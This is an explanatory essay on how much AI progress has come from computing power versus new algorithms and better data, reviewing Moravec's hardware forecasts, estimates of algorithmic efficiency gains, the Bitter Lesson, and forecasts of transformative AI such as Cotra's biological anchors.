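This is decent evidence that computing power mattered, though the programs of the 1990s also used different methods. Faster machines changed which ideas worked best. Moravec writes that at 1 MIPS the best programs were hand-crafted, while at 100 MIPS programs that learned from examples did better.

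In 1998, Hanson asked Moravec whether it would help to fire most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a simple calculation. He assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, that an ordinary research computer has 100, and that the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers would then have enough power in year 20. Firing half of them and doubling the power of the others' computers would bring the date forward to year 19. Firing all but ten would bring it forward to year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Even Moravec thought computing power was only the "pacing factor" and that people still had to make the discoveries.

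*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes Katja Grace's 2013 attempt to measure how much hardware and algorithms each contributed to progress. For chess and Go, she estimated how much a program's rating rises when its hardware doubles in speed, and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. Across several fields, the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. She considered this estimate optimistic because people tend to measure problems on which progress is fast.

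### What computing doesn't explain

Researchers now do something similar for language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Researchers call the improvement that this growth doesn't explain "algorithmic progress" and express it as a yearly gain in efficiency. If a model needs only a third as much training computation as a year earlier to reach the same level, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

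Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024. They began with a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. The researchers replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a newer model behaves like an older, larger model trained on more text. They fitted the formula to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency had grown almost threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the period.

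The formula assumes that everyone has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption is false and could badly distort the result, for example if the companies with the most computing also have the best methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than he had estimated, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

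Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. Models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training computation, k is the benefit of more computing, and b is the quality of its methods and data. To find k, they compared small and large models from the same family, which share a training recipe. They could do this for only three families, all made by Meta and with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so efficiency grew by a factor of

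e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

a year. Estimates from the separate families, with their margins of error, ran from 1 to 50. With k = 0.168, a 4.1-fold increase in computing adds 0.24 to capability, so computing and everything else contributed nearly equal amounts each year. The newest family has a lower k, 0.12. At that value, computing would account for only about 30% of the improvement.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how quickly other developers can match an existing level of performance with less computation. Aaron Scher chose a series of scores on a widely used index, found the model that had reached each score with the least training computation so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median rate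 was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the rates was about 60-fold.

The results for single scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that a few wastefully trained models had inflated the average. Scher left out two of them, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold a year. The critic accepted that catch-up progress was much faster than threefold a year. Both Scher and the critic thought a roughly 13-fold reduction over the following year was plausible for one of the best models of 2025.

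Catching up is easier than being first because a developer can distil a larger model or train on text it wrote. These estimates exclude the computation that produced the larger model. In one early case that Ho cites, distillation preserved 97% of a model's performance with 3% of the original training computation. The MIRI figure is therefore useful for predicting how soon a capability will spread, but much less useful for predicting when anyone will first reach a new one.

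| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Gain per year | Share of progress due to computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Prediction of text | 3× | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mainly recent models | Leading models' test scores | 6× (1–50×) | 44% |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Catching up with earlier models | 16–60× | Not comparable |

The last column assumes that computing grows 4.1-fold a year and compares that rate with the growth from better ideas on a logarithmic scale. Ho's own best guess for the growth from better ideas, after allowing for training done after a model's initial training on text, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. A 10-fold rate would put computing's share of progress at 38%.

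The answer also depends on the performance target. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an easy target makes computing look more important, because an old method can reach it with a little more of it. With a hard target, better algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress, because the old method might need an enormous amount of computing.

### Ideas that need large computers

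Ho points out that if efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, it would have improved about a million-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Gundlach and his colleagues looked for ideas that could account for the gains by training small models with various improvements removed. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and several together raised it by less than the product of their separate gains.

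They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. When the researchers extended the trend to the amounts of computing used in 2023, the move from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to how developers divide computing between more parameters and more text accounted for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. These multiply to about 3,400, still well short of 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the first two changes, which help more at larger scales.

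This makes it impossible to divide the credit cleanly. Suppose a new design is worth ten times as much computing as the old one in a training run of 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and a hundred times as much in a run of 10²² FLOPs. A company that starts with the old design and the smaller run multiplies its effective computing by 10 if it only switches designs, by 10,000 if it only moves to the larger run, and by a million if it does both. A million is ten times the product of the separate gains. That extra factor of ten requires both the new design and the larger run, so any rule for assigning it to one of them is arbitrary.

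Efficiency can even appear to improve without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same modern kind of transformer on more computing each year. Its models would get about 63% more efficient annually relative to an LSTM, but would always be twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that second measure there would be no progress.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so extending the results to 2023 means extrapolating across several orders of magnitude of computing. Careful tuning of a large LSTM might also narrow the gap. But if the result holds, it counts against McCarthy's view. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the improvements since 2012 might amount to only a factor of 20, less than the gain from hardware over a decade. The field found important ideas, but not ones that would have made the computers of 1976 much more intelligent.

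Researchers also need computing power to find ideas. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most of the clever methods would never have appeared if computing had stayed expensive, because people couldn't have afforded the trial and error needed to find them. A method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test. So if chips stopped improving, as Dettmers expects, progress in algorithms would probably slow too.

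### How much of the progress was data?

"Algorithmic progress" also includes better training data, which is neither more computing nor quite the kind of idea McCarthy had in mind. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this makes the name misleading.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They trained small models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as multiplying the computing by 12, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped only as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The old collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The new one started from a much larger crawl of the web, and its makers trained a program to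 pick the pages that would improve a model most.

Together, the two improvements produced about a 15-fold gain, less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying them would give. Patel and Han also warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. They think better recipes helped mainly by preventing failures that don't occur in small models, which made large training runs possible.

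Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy's program nanochat now reaches the same performance for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, better use of the chips 2.5, and better data 8. These are guesses, but they show how a 600-fold drop in cost can include only a fivefold improvement in learning methods. The factor for data supports Hanson's view in the earlier debate about simple principles, since much of the improvement came from giving the machines better content.

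### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for computing is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a machine learns from rewards). Sutton saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually stalls. Then someone overtakes them with a general method that can use far more computing. Sutton named search and learning as two kinds of method that keep improving as computing grows. He found the lesson bitter because researchers' insights into each problem turned out to matter so little.

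General methods are ideas too. Somebody had to invent the transformer, and an LSTM with the same computing would have done much worse. Reasoning models, which companies train by rewarding correct answers after long chains of thought, were another new idea. By one estimate that Gundlach and his colleagues cite, they brought about the same improvement as using ten times as much computing in initial training, although they use more computing each time they answer. Ho and colleagues find that capabilities began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024, and every model that set a new record after October of that year was a reasoning model. But the apparent speed-up began some months before the first reasoning models came out.

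Sutton can accept all of this. He objected to putting human knowledge of a particular problem into a program, and neither the transformer nor reinforcement learning does that. Both work because they make use of more computing. Epoch AI notes that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. So the successful ideas were few and fairly general, as McCarthy hoped, but they needed the large machines that Moravec wanted.

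Language models also fit the lesson less well because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Sutton has questioned whether they follow his lesson, and expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, also expects ideas to matter more again. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026.

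### How Moravec's forecasts turned out

In 2004, Moravec described how his expectations had changed. The table compares those expectations with what happened, treating one of his operations as roughly one FLOP.

| Date of forecast | Operations per second to match a brain | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors within about ten years, for a few billion dollars | Nobody paid for it |
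| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer in about 20 years, if AI got as much effort as weapons research | Supercomputers were fast enough by 1998, but did other work |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 | A $700 graphics card was fast enough in 2017 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s | A $2,000 graphics card was fast enough in 2025 |

The early forecasts failed because he overestimated how much anyone would spend on AI. The later ones were very accurate. A thousand dollars in 1998 is worth about two thousand today, so the price in the last forecast was almost exactly right, excluding the price of the rest of the computer.

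Moravec was right partly because of specialised circuits. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, pointed out in 1998 that Moravec assumed a general-purpose computer, and suggested that specialised circuits might reach his target sooner. Moravec mentioned graphics hardware as an example, but thought its advantage "may be fleeting". An ordinary desktop processor with 16 cores, each running 20 billion instructions a second, is still about 300 times short of the target.

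Moravec's prediction was further off on memory. He thought a machine needs about one byte for each instruction per second, so his brain-matching computer would have 100 terabytes. The RTX 4090, a 2022 card that comes close to his target speed, has 24 gigabytes, over 4,000 times less. His estimate of the brain's computing speed could also be wrong. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the same essay, estimated 10¹⁶ operations a second, in which case a machine that reached Moravec's target speed would still be a hundred times too slow.

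Moravec clearly expected machines to improve as computers did, but his hardware forecast did not claim that a human-level mind would arrive with the hardware. In 2026 a model small enough to run on a good graphics card can solve difficult school mathematics problems and repair real software, but it can't do all the intellectual work people do. Moravec also pictured human abilities as a landscape that machines would slowly flood, with chess and theorem proving in the foothills and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. He was right that everyday physical work would be hard for robots, but he didn't foresee that machines would hold a fluent conversation long before they could reliably tidy a kitchen.

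### Turning computing into dates

Ajeya Cotra, then at the research funder Open Philanthropy, built the most influential forecast of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She began with Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing and used several comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation the training might take:

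- The lifetime anchor counts what a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 30 years, that is 10²⁴ FLOPs. She gave this a weight of 5%.
- Three neural-network anchors start from a model about as large as a brain and estimate how much training it needs. The amount depends on whether the model must act for seconds or years before it finds out how well it did. Together they got 65%.
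- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, trained on tasks that take years to judge. It got 10%.
- The evolution anchor counts all the computing in the nervous systems of our ancestors, about 10⁴¹ FLOPs. It also got 10%.

She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that even more would be needed. She then projected the price of computing, how much companies would spend and the rate of algorithmic progress. Each year's chance of success depended on how much of the range had become affordable. This gave a median date of around 2050.

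The evolution anchor is probably far too high, for the same reasons as Winfield's estimate. The lifetime anchor, 10²⁴ FLOPs, seems too low for today's methods. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours amount to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs at a third of peak speed, which is 300 times as much. If that model isn't human-level, 10²⁴ FLOPs isn't enough with today's methods, though it may be enough for a child.

The rate of algorithmic progress is the most clearly outdated input. Cotra assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years. At that rate, five years of progress make Grok 4's training equivalent to roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs with 2020 methods. At Ho's rate of 10-fold a year, the equivalent is 3 × 10³¹. If a transformative model needs, say, 10³⁴ FLOPs with 2020 methods, Grok 4 was about eight million times too small at Cotra's rate, but only about 300 times too small at Ho's. Ho reports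 Scott Alexander's view that Cotra's slow rate may have made her date more than a decade too late, and thinks her latest estimate is probably somewhere in the 2030s. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has a similar problem. Its baseline rate, taken from computer vision, is about 2.5-fold a year, with an 80% range that ends at six-fold.

However, a forecaster can't simply replace the old rate with 10 and announce an earlier date. If much of the measured progress appears only because training runs keep growing, progress may slow once companies can no longer afford larger runs.

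Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a very different conclusion in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They counted AGI as transformative only if machines could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of a person. They divided the path to that point into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded.

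| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Machines can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running a human-equivalent machine costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
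| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The $25 step lowers the forecast the most, and it depends mostly on how much computing a brain is assumed to do. At the purchase and electricity costs given earlier, an H100 costs 75 cents an hour over five years, so $25 an hour buys the use of about 33 of them, or 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at peak speed. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, hardware passed this step before the paper came out. If a mind needs 10¹⁷, the price has to fall threefold. If it needs 10²¹, the price has to fall 30,000-fold, which would be very hard by 2043.

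The energy step also depends on how much computing each machine needs. A billion machines at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 143 gigawatts on Nvidia's Rubin systems, roughly an eighth of the generating capacity of the United States. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, they would need twelve times the country's capacity. The chance of building enough power stations therefore depends more on the computing requirement, which is a question for neuroscience, than on the electricity industry.

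For some work, machines already meet the price step. Couch's coding agents used less than $25 of tokens in a day, though he was there to supervise them. The required robots still don't exist, and wars and pandemics remain possible. Multiplying ten probabilities also compounds any error they share. Raising the price step to 90% and the learning step to 80% lifts the total from 0.4% to about 4.5%. Someone who asks only about intellectual work, and only whether such a machine exists, can also drop the steps for robots and massive production, which raises the total to 16%. A large part of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's "less than 1%" therefore comes from how much they required of the machines.

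### Forecasting a missing insight

Both models treat computing as a main constraint, so someone who thinks a simple idea is missing would need to change either one before using it. McCarthy's own forecasts show how hard it is to predict progress that depends on new ideas. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Moravec's claim that McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that conceptual breakthroughs were needed, and he thought such a machine would take "five to 500 years".

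McCarthy's answer is a sensible kind of forecast for a discovery. If he thought the discovery was equally likely to come during each doubling of the wait, his median was 50 years, which would be 2027. Someone who made that forecast in 1977 and thinks the idea is still missing in 2026 would now give it about an 8% chance of being discovered in the next ten years, and their median would be more than a century away.

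That calculation treats all years alike, which is too pessimistic for a growing field. If research effort doubles every five years, the next five years will contain as much research as all the years before them, so the long wait so far is weaker evidence of another long wait. Research could also speed up if machines started doing much of it. Someone who believes that only a few simple principles are missing should therefore keep a wide range of dates, with a real chance of success soon. They should revise those dates when someone finds a method that learns far more from the same data and computing, but hardly at all when training runs grow another tenfold.

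Byrnes expects the new method to need neither large computers nor huge collections of human text. He thinks the history of language models suggests that people quickly get close to the best available efficiency once they know what they are trying to do, though he doesn't consider this strong evidence. If the method runs on small machines, researchers could also test improvements in hours instead of months. He therefore expects a sudden jump to superintelligence after the discovery, while a forecaster who thinks computing is the constraint would expect companies to spend years building larger data centres.

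The transformer gives reason to be cautious about this view too, because it needed large computers to show its advantage. If the same is true of the missing idea, somebody may already have tried it and given up, as Carmack suspects happened with many older methods.
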